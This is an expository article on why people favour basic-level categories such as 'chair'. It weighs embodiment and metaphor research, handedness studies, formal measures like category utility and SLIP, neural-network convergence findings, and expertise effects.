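The body can also set a boundary that the mind stores in an abstract code. Warehouse staff, for example, might sort boxes by whether lifting them takes one person or two, and record each box in a computer as a 1 or a 2. The division depends entirely on human strength, although nothing in the record resembles lifting. Human hands could similarly have made it useful to separate some objects from others, even if the brain records the result in amodal symbols. So the failure to replicate the sentence effect is not evidence against the body account of the basic level, nor would a successful replication have supported it.

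Barsalou's idea of variable embodiment connects the two claims. He thought that intelligent systems with different senses might develop different concepts, because the fragments they stored would have different content. Even people with normal colour vision perceive colours slightly differently, so each may simulate a slightly different yellow when looking for bananas. But amodal theories can accept much of this, because a mind cannot translate into code what its senses never picked up. Its categories would therefore depend on its senses under either theory.

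Barsalou discussed a simple kind of artificial network whose input units register an object's features and whose inner units form something like a concept. Training starts from small random connection strengths, so the inner patterns have an arbitrary relation to the input, and he regarded many such networks as amodal for that reason. Such a network has no simulator for "chair" in his sense, but it could still learn to group chairs together if its input features or training feedback distinguished them from tables.

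## Abstract concepts and bodily experience

An account based on handling objects leaves out much of what people think about, such as prices, promises and hours. Lakoff and Johnson extend the body account to these abstract matters, arguing that people understand them by drawing on experiences that every human body provides, such as standing upright, moving forward and putting things into other things. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, people share many abstract concepts for much the same reason that, on the body account, they share "chair".

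### Containers and piles

In *The Body in the Mind* (1987), Johnson called the basic units of this process image schemas, which are simple, recurring patterns of bodily experience such as containment. Children put toys in boxes and food in their mouths, and they walk in and out of rooms. Each of these experiences involves an inside, an outside and a boundary. The pattern also lets people infer that if a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is in the drawer.

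Lakoff proposed that people think of categories as containers too. On this view, people learn from handling objects that whatever is in a purse is also in the drawer that holds the purse, and they reuse that knowledge when they reason that kitchen chairs must be furniture because kitchen chairs are in the category of chairs and chairs are in the category of furniture.

Lakoff and Johnson had already introduced conceptual metaphor in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). A conceptual metaphor is a systematic link that lets people think about one kind of thing, usually abstract, in terms of another, usually concrete. One example is "more is up", which they see behind phrases such as "rising prices" and "a high income". In a Japanese review of the dispute over metaphor in the journal *Cognition*, Nabeshima (2005) explains that this metaphor comes from experience, since a pile gets higher as things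 are added to it. Someone who has often seen quantity and height increase together can use height to reason about quantity. For example, if rents are above wages and wages are above pensions, then rents are above pensions, just as the top book in a stack is above the bottom one.

However, these inferences don't need a metaphor. Quantities have an order whether or not anyone pictures them as heights, and one category can include another whether or not anyone pictures it as a container. The container metaphor can also mislead. A worker may be in a union that is in trouble without being in trouble, and a person must already know something about unions and trouble to see this.

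"More is up" also does not depend much on the human body. Piles rise as objects are added because of gravity and the solidity of objects, and a camera could record the pattern as well as a person could. On the world-structure account, any observer should find it. "Good is up" is more likely to have a bodily origin, because people tend to stand tall when they are proud and slouch when they are dejected.

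### Left-handers and right-handers

The effects of bodily experience on abstract concepts are hard to separate from those of language, since English speakers who slouch when they are sad also say they feel "down". In *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Casasanto looked for a case in which the two should have different effects. English idioms favour the right, as in "my right-hand man" and "two left feet", but left-handers act more easily on their left. If people associate good things with the side where they act more easily, left-handers should associate them with the left, despite the idioms.

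Casasanto told students about a cartoon character who loved zebras and hated pandas, or the reverse. Some students saw a box on each side of the character and had to draw the good animal in the box that best represented good things, and the bad animal in the other. Most right-handers drew the good animal on the right, and most left-handers drew it on the left. Other students had one box above the character and one below, and 83% of right-handers and 89% of left-handers put the good animal on top. The two groups therefore differed only on left and right, where their bodily experiences also differed.

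He then repeated the left–right test in the Netherlands, where only one of 100 participants guessed that it concerned handedness. Another Dutch group answered aloud, so ease of drawing could not explain their choice of box. These studies included very few left-handers. Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go*, repeated the first experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries, who wrote or typed each animal's initial instead of drawing it.

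| Test | Left-handers who put the good animal on the left | Right-handers who put the good animal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Casasanto, United States, drawing | 14 of 19 (74%) | 57 of 85 (67%) |
| Casasanto, Netherlands, drawing | 10 of 14 (71%) | 57 of 86 (66%) |
| Casasanto, Netherlands, speaking | 6 of 7 (86%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Yamada and colleagues, 12 countries | 90 of 154 (58%) | 1,258 of 2,068 (61%) |

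If handedness made no difference, right-handers and left-handers would put the good animal on the right equally often. In Casasanto's first test, 67% of right-handers and 26% of left-handers put it there, a gap of 41 percentage points. In the replication, 61% and 42% did, a gap of 19 points. The effect is real, but it seems to be about half as large as it first appeared.

Yamada and colleagues concluded that individual experience, not culture, determines the association, but the share of right-handers who put the good animal on the right varied between countries, from 77% in India to 44% in Iran. Iran's low figure might reflect the fact that Persian is written from right to left, but Hebrew is too, and 65% of right-handers in Israel chose the right. The researchers did not test the differences between countries statistically because each country had so few left-handers, so culture may still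 have some influence.

Left- and right-handers might also differ from birth in how their brains process emotion. *Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* proposes a test. If ease of movement causes the association, then changing how easily people use each hand should change it. Casasanto and Chrysikou (2011), in *When Left Is "Right"*, studied people who had been right-handed before a stroke disabled one hand. Those who had lost the use of their left hand still associated good with the right, but those who had lost the use of their right hand associated good with the left. In a second experiment, healthy right-handers stood dominoes up using both hands, with a bulky ski glove on one hand. Wearing the glove on the right hand had a similar effect to losing the use of that hand. This is the best evidence in the field that bodily experience causes an abstract association, because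 the participants' language and upbringing stayed the same.

The effect does not appear in every task. In *Can you handle this?*, a thesis from the University of Texas, people turned over cards with one hand and rated the picture on each. Neither the hand they used nor a slippery glove on the dominant hand affected their ratings. These participants did not have to choose between left and right, so the effect may depend on such a choice. In the word experiments in *Space-valence mapping of social concepts*, the effect appeared when people pressed a left or right key to say whether a word was positive or negative, but not when they only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word.

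Even so, this research has held up better than the work on sentences and movement. In *Does Body-Specificity Stand on Solid Ground?*, Dapica, Santiago and Solana (2025) used the spread of p-values across the published studies to estimate what share of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. The estimate was 71% to 76% overall, and 81% to 90% for the 20 studies that either compared left-handers with right-handers or tested right-handers whose dominant hand was impaired.

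It is less clear what these studies show about concepts. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* takes Casasanto's results as evidence that abstract concepts must in some way be tied to perception and movement. In one of his experiments, people judged which of two alien creatures looked more honest, intelligent, attractive or happy. Of those who favoured one side, 65% of left-handers favoured the creatures on the left and 54% of right-handers favoured those on the right. So the side can sway a judgment when people have almost no other information. But a left-hander and a right-hander would presumably agree that returning a lost wallet is honest, so people can associate "good" with different sides of the page and still agree on what counts as good.

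### The past in front

Whereas the handedness studies compare people with different bodies within a culture, research on time compares cultures whose members have similar bodies. English speakers talk as if the future were ahead of them and the past behind, which fits the experience of walking, since the places a person will reach next are in front. *The tangle of space and time in human cognition* (Núñez and Cooperrider, 2013) reports that this pattern is widespread and that no systematic study has described a culture that never treats time as space.

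Speakers of Aymara, a language of the Andes, reverse the usual direction of time, placing the past in front of them and the future behind. The Aymara word *nayra* means "eye" or "front" and also refers to the past, while *qhipa* means "back" or "behind" and also refers to the future. In *With the Future Behind Them*, Núñez and Sweetser (2006) analyzed both the language and the gestures people made as they talked. The gestures matched the words: speakers pointed forward for the past and backward for the future.

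Bodily experience can explain this pattern too. People can see what is in front of them, and they know the past but not the future. Because human eyes and feet point the same way, the front can stand for the past, which a person has seen, or for the future, where a person is going. The claim that bodily experience supplies the material for abstract concepts can therefore still hold, but it predicts much less, because the same body is compatible with opposite results and some other factor must determine which one occurs.

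The Yupno of Papua New Guinea place the past downhill and the future uphill, whichever way they are facing, so the slope of the land matters more than the front and back of the body. Writing direction also has a strong influence. English speakers tend to lay out a series of events from left to right, and speakers of languages written from right to left tend to do the reverse. All humans may treat time as space, but the direction they use seems to depend on where they live and what they have learned.

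### What idioms can prove

Lakoff and Johnson first argued for conceptual metaphor mainly from everyday phrases, which risks circularity. If the only evidence that people think of quantity as height is that they talk about rising prices, then this supposed way of thinking cannot also explain why they talk that way. The psychologist Gregory Murphy added that Lakoff and Johnson had assumed only the physical sense of a word like "rise" was literal. "Inflation is rising" counts as a metaphor because of that assumption, so it cannot be evidence for the theory.

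Murphy (1996), in *On metaphoric representation*, distinguished two versions of the claim. In the strong version, people have no separate concept of love and understand it only by referring to something else, such as a journey. Murphy found this incoherent. A person must already know something about love to realise that it can reach a dead end, as a journey can, but doesn't need petrol. In the weaker version, people do have a concept of love, and the metaphor has shaped it. Murphy considered this possible but thought that similarity between the two domains could explain much of the evidence. Love affairs and journeys both have beginnings, obstacles and endings, and people may notice the likeness without having built one concept from the other.

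The psychologist Raymond Gibbs replied that people construct concepts temporarily, as they need them. Critics pointed out that this conflicts with Lakoff and Johnson's view that the conceptual system is stored in long-term memory. Evidence that does not come from idioms is a better reply to the charge of circularity. Left-handers prefer the left, although English idioms favour the right. Núñez and Cooperrider report that Kuuk Thaayorre, an Australian language, has no spatial metaphors for time, yet its speakers' gestures and other behaviour show that they place time in space. These cases answer the charge for side and time, but not for the many metaphors supported only by lists of phrases. McGlone (2007) complained that communication scholars continued to infer people's attitudes from such phrases and rarely examined the theory's assumptions.

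Researchers have also tried to show that activating a physical idea changes how people think about the related abstract one, with mixed results. Williams and Bargh (2008) found that people who had plotted two points far apart on graph paper reported feeling less close to their families than people who had plotted points near each other. Harold Pashler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and found no such effect. Like the failure to replicate the sentence effect, this removes evidence that supporters of the theory, including Casasanto, had cited, but it does not refute the theory.

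### Number and democracy

Number is a difficult case for the theory. An experiment by Fischer and colleagues suggested that just seeing a small digit shifts attention to the left and a large digit shifts it to the right, as if people carried a number line in their heads. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,105 people, the effects were tiny and went in the expected direction only half the time.

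Experience with piles can teach someone what "more" means, but explaining negative numbers and the square root of two is a larger problem, since no pile has that many stones. Lakoff and Núñez answered in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people combine several metaphors, such as collecting objects and moving along a path. Steps backward past the starting point could then stand for negative numbers. This is an ingenious account of how mathematics might be taught or invented, but it is harder to show that a person who understands negative numbers is thinking of steps.

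"Democracy" raises a different difficulty. People describe it with metaphors of balance ("balance of power"), containment (voters put a party "in office") and height ("bringing down" a government), but these schemas apply equally well to a monarchy with a strong nobility. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of elections and who may vote in them, which no image schema supplies. Defenders can reply that metaphors only add structure to concepts that people also represent in other ways. Casasanto took this position on emotions, suggesting that spatial metaphors help people compare and reason about feelings that would otherwise be vague. This position is sensible, but it means bodily experience explains only part of each concept.

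Casasanto also noted that people associate "polite" with the top of a screen and "rude" with the bottom, although politeness has no obvious posture. They may have learned this link from language. If so, only the historical version of the body account could explain it, in which bodies shaped the language long ago.

### Spatial judgments without a body

Researchers can use language models to test whether words alone are enough. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gave models versions of three psychological experiments on image schemas. In one task, models rated how strongly phrases containing "stand" involved a schema such as balance. In another, they matched verbs, including "lifted" and "bombed", to simple pictures such as arrows.

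The models' answers often correlated with people's, especially for the larger models, although they diverged on some schemas. The version of GPT-4 that could process images reached correlations of 0.56 to 0.57 on the picture task, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but some of its answers looked random. One version of IDEFICS, another model, chose the left-pointing arrow for every verb. The comparison of ratings was also unfair, because people can adjust their rating of one phrase in light of another, whereas the models rated each phrase separately. GPT-4 gave "stand in awe" a higher score for balance than a clock standing on a mantelpiece. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

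A perfect match would show that a learner can acquire these judgments without a body of its own, but only from text written by people who had bodies, as with ChatGPT's answers about objects of different sizes. Handedness would be a more revealing test, because idioms favor the right, while left-handers can learn from daily life that the left is the easier side. A model trained on text could learn of left-handers' preference by reading Casasanto, but it has no dominant hand to give it a preference of its own.

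Shared bodies may therefore also produce shared concepts through experiences that regularly occur together, without anyone handling the thing itself. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for concepts of objects. Warren could predict from a person's leg length when a step would stop being "climbable", but none of the research on metaphor uses bodily measurements to predict when "honest" or "expensive" stops applying. That research also leaves open whether abstract concepts have a basic level.

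## The world-structure account: measures of how informative a category is

To test the world-structure account, psychologists have looked for a formula that takes a list of objects and their features and picks the best level of category. None of the proposed formulas includes anything about the human body, so one that reliably picked the basic level would support the account, as long as the list of features didn't already depend on the body.

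An invented example, which comes from no experiment, makes the formulas easier to compare. Imagine a world of eight equally common objects with 22 features between them:

| Level | Categories | Distinctive features of each category |
|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | furniture, tools | 1 (furniture: stands on the floor) |
| Basic | chair, bed, hammer, saw | 3 (chair: has a backrest, you sit down on it, you lean back in it) |
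| Subordinate | kitchen chair, armchair and six others | 1 (armchair: has armrests) |

A category's distinctive features belong to all its members and to nothing else. An armchair therefore has five features: one it shares with all furniture, three more it shares with the kitchen chair, and its armrests.

### Two simple measures and their product

Rosch and colleagues suggested in 1976 that basic categories might have the highest cue validity. Cue validity, written P(c|f), is the probability that a thing belongs to category c given that it has feature f. Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that cue validity cannot single out basic categories, because it never falls as a category gets broader. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so a thing with a backrest is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. A thing with wings is more likely to be an animal than a bird, because bats and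 bees have wings too.

Category validity, P(f|c), is the reverse probability, that a member of the category has the feature. It has the opposite fault of favoring narrow categories, whose members vary less and so have more predictable features. A robin is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general, since some birds are penguins. If category validity determined the basic level, people would call everything by the most specific name they knew.

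In 1983 the psychologist Gregory Jones proposed multiplying the two, a product he called collocation. For the backrest in the invented example, the three measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Furniture | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Category validity | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Collocation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The product is highest at the middle level, chair, because in this example all chairs, and only chairs, have a backrest. Jones then assigned each feature to the category where its product was highest, and predicted that the basic level would have the most features. In the example, furniture has one feature, chair has three and kitchen chair has one.

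The trade-off also seems to matter outside naming. In *Heuristics for Choosing Features to Represent Stimuli*, Zeigenfuse and Lee (2010) tried to use a small selection of features to predict people's judgments of how similar pairs of animals or man-made things are. Selecting features by collocation worked about as well as selecting them by cue validity or category validity, whichever did better.

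Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, objected that Jones had given no reason to multiply the two quantities rather than combine them some other way, or to let each feature count for only one category. These choices affect the result, because if we add up the products for all the features in the example, furniture scores 5, chair 4.5 and kitchen chair 2.75, and the broadest category again scores highest.

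### Deriving category utility from a guessing game

Corter and Gluck started from the idea that categories are useful for guessing features, and turned it into a formula by imagining a guessing game.

A player has to guess whether an unseen object has feature f and knows only how common f is. Experiments on guessing suggest that people match probabilities, so if 60% of objects have the feature, they guess "present" about 60% of the time. The player therefore guesses that f is present with probability P(f), and the object has f with probability P(f). The guess is independent of whether the object has f, so the player correctly guesses that f is present with probability P(f)².

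Now someone tells the player that the object belongs to category c. The player guesses f with probability P(f|c), and the chance of being right rises or falls to P(f|c)². The gain from the message is P(f|c)² − P(f)². But the player receives the message only when the object really is in c, which happens with probability P(c), and gains nothing the rest of the time. Multiplying by P(c) and adding up the gains for all features gives category utility:

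CU(c) = P(c) Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Corter and Gluck use the example of tabloid newspapers. Suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers. The cover picture then adds 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15, to the category's score. Black ink adds nothing, because all newspapers use it.

The formula contains the trade-off that Jones was looking for. P(c) is higher for broad categories, because a message about furniture is useful more often than one about kitchen chairs. The squared terms tend to be higher for narrow categories, because their features can be predicted with more certainty. If half of all furniture has a backrest, the squared term for furniture is 0.25. Splitting furniture into chairs, which all have one, and beds, which have none, gives squared terms of 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

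Always guessing the more likely answer would score better than matching probabilities, so the player in the game is not perfectly rational. Corter and Gluck assumed matching because people do it. The assumption probably makes little difference, since Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, had already found that other guessing strategies barely changed the ranking of categories, as long as the player did best when a feature was certain and worst when the odds were even. They also gave a version based on information theory, in which a category's utility is how much it reduces uncertainty about features. The two versions nearly always agreed.

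### How well the formula fits

Corter and Gluck tested the formula on three of the feature lists that Rosch's students produced, and on two experiments in which people learned nonsense names for unfamiliar drawings. In the drawing experiments, the preferred level was the one at which people most quickly confirmed that a drawing matched a name.

| Material | Utility, top level | Utility, middle level | Utility, bottom level | Level people preferred |
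|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0 | 1.37 | 0.71 | middle |
| Fruit | 0 | 1.13 | 0.69 | middle |
| Furniture | 0 | 1.54 | 0.84 | middle |
| Invented tools | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.30 | middle |
| Drawings, first grouping | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | top |
| Drawings, second grouping | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 | middle |
| Drawings, third grouping | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | bottom |

The results for real objects are weaker than they look, because Corter and Gluck treated fruit as the whole world when they calculated the utility of "fruit". In that world, learning that something is a fruit adds no information, so the top level was bound to score zero. When they added an imaginary second group of objects that shared no features with the first, the right level scored highest for only five of the nine basic categories. "Fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When the two groups shared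 a couple of features, such as being sweet, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit". Corter and Gluck reasonably said that a total lack of overlap was unrealistic, but the test shows that the result depends on what else is in the world.

Better evidence comes from a 1983 experiment in which Joachim Hoffmann and his colleague Ziessler grouped eight simple drawings in three ways, varying how much the drawings in a category had in common at each level. People preferred the top level of one grouping, the middle of another and the bottom of the third. The participants all had human bodies, had not learned the names as children, and only looked at the drawings. So the arrangement of features alone can change which level people prefer, which an account based only on handling objects would not predict. It is less certain whether this also explains the preference for "chair", because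 people do much more with chairs than look at them.

Category utility did worse on a wider set of results. *Debunking the Basic Level* (Gosselin and Schyns, 1997) tested whether each measure correctly ranked the three levels by recognition speed in eight experiments, four of them from Murphy's *Parts in object concepts* (1991). Category utility ranked 12 of the 24 levels correctly, while Jones's score ranked 20 correctly. Category utility seems to be biased against narrow categories. For it to match the speed at which experts recognised breeds of dog and kinds of bird, each narrow category would have needed at least 29 extra features of its own.

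Jones's score had failed badly in Corter and Gluck's tests, apparently because of how they applied it. Their figures for fruit fit a procedure that follows one chain of categories at a time, such as Concord grapes, grapes and fruit. Features that only apples have then count towards "fruit", because no narrower category in that chain has them. Gosselin and Schyns compared all the categories at once, so the same features counted towards "apple".

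### SLIP and the speed of recognition

Gosselin and Schyns had a rival model, which they later called SLIP (Strategy Length and Internal Practicability). It describes how quickly someone could check that an object belongs to a category. *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2000) explains it with a car park that contains a pink Porsche, a pink Toyota and a lime-green Porsche. To find the pink Porsche, a person must check both colour and shape, so the strategy has a length of two. Practicability is how easy each check is, and it is higher when any one of several features would be enough.

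In the model, an ideal observer makes the fewest checks it can, but its attention sometimes slips to a random feature. If attention slips with probability p, and a share q of the features would settle the current step, that step takes 1/(1 − p(1 − q)) checks on average. In the invented world, any of three features out of 22 identifies a chair. If p is 0.5, recognising a chair takes 1.76 checks, compared with 1.91 for either furniture or a kitchen chair. The slips matter because a randomly chosen feature is more likely to be useful when a category has many features of its own.

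Gosselin and Schyns tested this on 70 students, who learned two-level taxonomies of chains of three-dimensional shapes. When the levels differed in how many checks they needed, students took an average of 922 milliseconds at the level that needed one and 1,248 at the level that needed two. It made no difference which level was broader. Having more distinctive features also cut the time by about 80 milliseconds. SLIP predicted all seven comparisons between levels, while Jones's score predicted five and category utility predicted four.

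These experiments are more convincing than fits to older data. Gosselin and Schyns noted that most published experiments found the middle level fastest, then the top, then the bottom, so a model that always predicted this order would be right 58% of the time. SLIP explains how quickly people use categories they already have, whereas Corter and Gluck wanted to explain why some categories survive in a language. They warned against treating their formula as a theory of how people learn. A community could keep "chair" because the category is informative, and SLIP could still explain why its members recognise chairs quickly.

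### Programs that form their own categories

If informative categories exist in the world, a program should be able to find them without being given their names. In 1987 the computer scientist Douglas Fisher built category utility into a program called COBWEB. *The Structure and Formation of Natural Categories* (Fisher and Langley, 1990) describes the program in detail. COBWEB receives objects one at a time as lists of features. For each new object, it calculates the average utility that would result from adding the object to each existing category or starting a new one, and chooses the option with the highest average. It repeats this inside the chosen category, building a tree of categories from general to specific.

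Fisher and Langley gave COBWEB the voting records of members of the US Congress. When they hid one fact about a new member, the program found the most similar record in its tree and used it to fill in the missing fact. It predicted a member's party correctly about 90% of the time, but a vote on immigration, which had little to do with the other votes, only 55% of the time. COBWEB can build different trees from the same objects if they are presented in a different order, although it can merge and split categories to repair some early mistakes.

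COBWEB had no body and wasn't told which category each politician belonged to, so a learner can form useful categories without a body or labels. However, people had chosen which votes to record. Fisher and Langley also compared human reaction times with a version of the formula that used only the features present in the object. It put all three levels of the invented tools in the same order as the reaction times did. But they used the tree that the human participants had learned, so the result doesn't show that COBWEB would have formed the same levels on its own.

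A recent version of COBWEB returns to information as the measure of a good category. It builds its tree to maximise the mutual information between categories and features, which is how much knowing the category reduces uncertainty about the features. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) propose that people also learn the categories that maximise this quantity. In one classic experiment with simple shapes, the program's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence in their answers, compared with 0.91 for an influential earlier model by the psychologist John Anderson.

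Like people, the program also learned the typical members of a category first and the exceptions later. MacLellan and colleagues report that they tried several values of one setting to get this pattern, and at low values the program learned the exceptions immediately. They didn't test the basic level, because the experiments they simulated used categories at only one level of generality. Their results support the general idea that people seek informative categories, but don't show that this explains why people say "chair".

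### The same formula with fewer features

So far the invented learner has been able to sit on chairs, and category utility can show what happens when it cannot. "Chair" covers a quarter of the eight objects. Knowing that something is a chair makes four features certain and gives a 50% chance each of the armrests and the kitchen chair's own feature. The squares of these probabilities add up to 4 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 4.5. Without any message, the squared probabilities of all 22 features add up to 1.375. The difference is 3.125, and multiplying it by the quarter of objects that are chairs gives a category utility of 0.78.

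The first row below gives the results for all three levels. The second row is for a learner that cannot sit or grasp and therefore loses two of the three features of each basic category. It can still register a chair's backrest, but not sitting down or leaning back.

| Features available | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 14, without sitting or grasping | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

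The middle level scores highest in the first case and the top level in the second, though the objects and the formula are the same. The list of features used to calculate category utility depends on the categorizer's body, even though the formula does not, so a defender of the body account could accept every equation in this field.

The exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because they depend on which features are counted. They are sums over the whole list, including features that no member of the category has, as in Corter and Gluck's calculation for fruit. If one counts only features that some member has, the top level is already slightly ahead with all 22 features, by 1.03 to 1.01. The finding that the middle level loses its advantage with the shorter list is more robust. Jones's score then gives each level one feature, and SLIP predicts the same recognition time for all three.

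The body could affect the result in other ways. The formula treats all features as equally important, but Corter and Gluck suggested that researchers could give more weight to features that people notice more. A creature that sits would presumably give more weight to a seat than a snake would. The probabilities also depend on which objects a creature encounters, so they would be different for a creature that lives underwater and rarely encounters chairs.

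Defenders of the world-structure account can reasonably reply that real features come in bundles. Things people can sit on also tend to have a flat surface at a certain height, legs that hold it up, and a shape that a camera or a bat's sonar could detect. A learner that cannot sit loses one feature of the bundle but may still detect several others. The formula uses only the probabilities of features, so a new feature that occurs in exactly the same objects fully replaces a lost one. In the invented world, a learner that lost two features of each basic category and gained one through another sense would prefer the middle level again, by 0.59 to 0.56.

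Fisher and Langley explain why categories tend to capture such bundles. A category whose members share many correlated features makes all of those features easy to predict, so it has high category utility, even though category utility does not measure correlations between features. The reply therefore implies that a learner with different senses will often find the same clusters. It fails if those senses pick up bundles that cut across human categories. Smell, for example, might group a pine chair with a pine table and a leather armchair with a saddle. Only studies of actual learners can show which of these happens.

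### Whether all learners converge

The AI researcher John Wentworth makes a broader claim. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide range of minds will settle on largely the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. *Natural Latents* (2025) offers two arguments for this, both about a hidden variable, such as whether an object is a chair, that accounts for how the object's observable parts go together.

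The first argument is that a system that predicts some observations from others, but cannot store or transmit everything, will tend to keep the smallest summary that still allows the prediction. The second is that a system that must cope with missing information will tend to track whatever it can infer from any one of several different observations. For example, a person can tell that there is a chair under a table from either the legs or the backrest alone. Certain variables, which the paper calls natural latents, fit both descriptions.

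The paper presents these arguments as intuitive expectations, and only for cases in which a natural latent exists. Neither argument explains why a learner should prefer the basic-level category "chair" to "furniture" or "kitchen chair", since all three might be useful summaries. The summary also depends on which observations a learner makes, so the hypothesis has the same problem as category utility.

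In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that artificial neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and researchers can compare two networks by checking whether items with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. Huh and colleagues reported that the representations of two networks are more alike when the networks are more capable, even if one was trained on images and the other on text.

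*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend was an artefact. Some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more chances for a coincidental match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and texts to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure of only whether two networks give an item the same nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

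The latest criticism, made in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), is that this conclusion was too narrow. The measure of neighbours ignored distances, while the overall measures depended on them. For a fairer comparison, the researchers joined all the items for each network into a single tree with the shortest possible links, and counted how many links two networks shared. This agreement also grew with the networks' capacity, so convergence extends beyond close neighbours. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

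Distances matter for the basic level because it stands out by how much similarity among members changes between levels. Similarity rises steeply from "furniture" to "chair" but only slightly from "chair" to "kitchen chair". Two networks could both place a kitchen chair nearest to an armchair but differ in the size of these steps. Their most informative categories could then be at different levels.

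The networks in these studies also learned from photographs and text that people produced, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about a learner that gathers its own data with a different kind of body.

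## The communication account: knowledge, naming and use

Formulas such as category utility rate a category by its features, whereas the communication account starts with who uses the category and what they need to say. Brown first considered whether shortness or frequency could explain the names adults choose when they talk to children. Adults believe that children need short words, and short words tend to be common, which would explain why people say "dog" and not "quadruped". But "fruit" is shorter and more common than "pineapple", and adults still call a pineapple a pineapple. Counting only the occasions on which people name a pineapple would make "pineapple" the more common word, but it would only restate the habit Brown wanted to explain.

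He answered that names group things as people need to group them. In a shop, any dime can replace another, but a nickel cannot. The same man may be papa to his own children, Mr. Jones to the children next door and a policeman to a child who is lost. Some parents at first call every coin "money", because a toddler only needs to learn not to put coins in the mouth or drop them down the register. When a family buys a new chair that the children may not sit on, it becomes "the good chair". The children could sit on it as easily as on the old ones, so the new name comes from a household rule rather than from what their bodies can do.

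Children also learn the level from what they hear. Brown pointed out that a child may call every four-legged animal "dog", and that parents respond by teaching the child to stop calling cats dogs, not by teaching the word "quadruped". Adults can also pick up a word's level from how people use it. Choe and Papafragou (2025) found that broad and basic nouns tend to occur in different contexts, and that contexts typical of broad nouns led adults learning a new word to guess that it had a broad meaning.

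Brown relied on everyday examples, and we can easily think of a use for a category once we know its name. A better test would be whether people with different knowledge or needs prefer different levels.

### Bird and dog experts

The former aircraft mechanic in Rosch's experiment, who described different movements for different planes, provided an accidental test of this kind. Rosch and her colleagues also imagined an antique dealer for whom Chippendale and Hepplewhite chairs were basic categories, but who saw no more difference between ordinary kitchen and living room chairs than anyone else did. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the idea properly. They recruited 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers with at least ten years' experience, mostly through local clubs. Nobody was an expert on both dogs and birds, so each group could serve as novices in the other's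 field.

In the first experiment, the experts had two minutes to list the features of each category. The researchers counted a feature of robins as new only if the person had not already listed it for birds. Outside their own field, the experts listed many more new features for "bird" or "dog" than for specific kinds. In their own field, they listed almost as many for the specific kinds as for "bird" or "dog".

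In the second, they named pictures as quickly as they could, about one every two seconds. The set mixed four birds and four dogs with 78 other pictures. The experts used a specific name, such as "robin" or "beagle", for 57% of the pictures in their own field but only 21% of those in the other. The researchers checked afterwards and left out any picture that a person could not name specifically, so forgotten names do not explain the difference. Expertise changed naming more among birdwatchers, who used specific names for 74% of the birds, than among dog experts, who used them for 40% of the dogs.

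The third experiment was a matching task like Rosch's, with written names. These are the average times for correct matches:

| Group and pictures | Specific name | Basic name | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms | 753 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms | 826 ms |
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms | 704 ms |
| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms | 665 ms |

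Experts were fastest with the basic name for the less familiar animal, as people usually are, but in their own field they were about as fast with the specific name. Both groups had human bodies and saw the same pictures, so having a human body cannot by itself determine the basic level.

Tanaka and Taylor concluded that the specific level had become easier for experts to use, not that the basic level had moved. They defined the basic level partly by shape, and even to an expert, "dog" is still the broadest category whose members look much alike. But if the basic level is whichever level people prefer, the birdwatchers' basic level did move for naming, though not clearly for recognition. Tanaka and Philibert's later book, *The Expertise of Perception* (2022), describes the effect of expertise as a downward shift in recognition.

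Whole communities may differ in the same way. Tanaka and Taylor cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, who usually identify common plants at the level of oak, and whose children learn such names before broader ones. Farmers presumably have more reason to tell plants apart than students at Berkeley did.

### When the general level wins

People can also recognise things at a more general level at least as quickly as at the basic level. Rosch and colleagues had concluded that people recognise a thing as a dog before they recognise it as an animal. In 2009, Marc Macé and colleagues reported that people could tell that a picture contained an animal at least as fast as they could tell that it contained a dog or a bird. Tanaka and Taylor describe work by Murphy and Wisniewski in which people recognised objects as quickly at the superordinate level as at the basic one when the objects appeared in a suitable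 scene.

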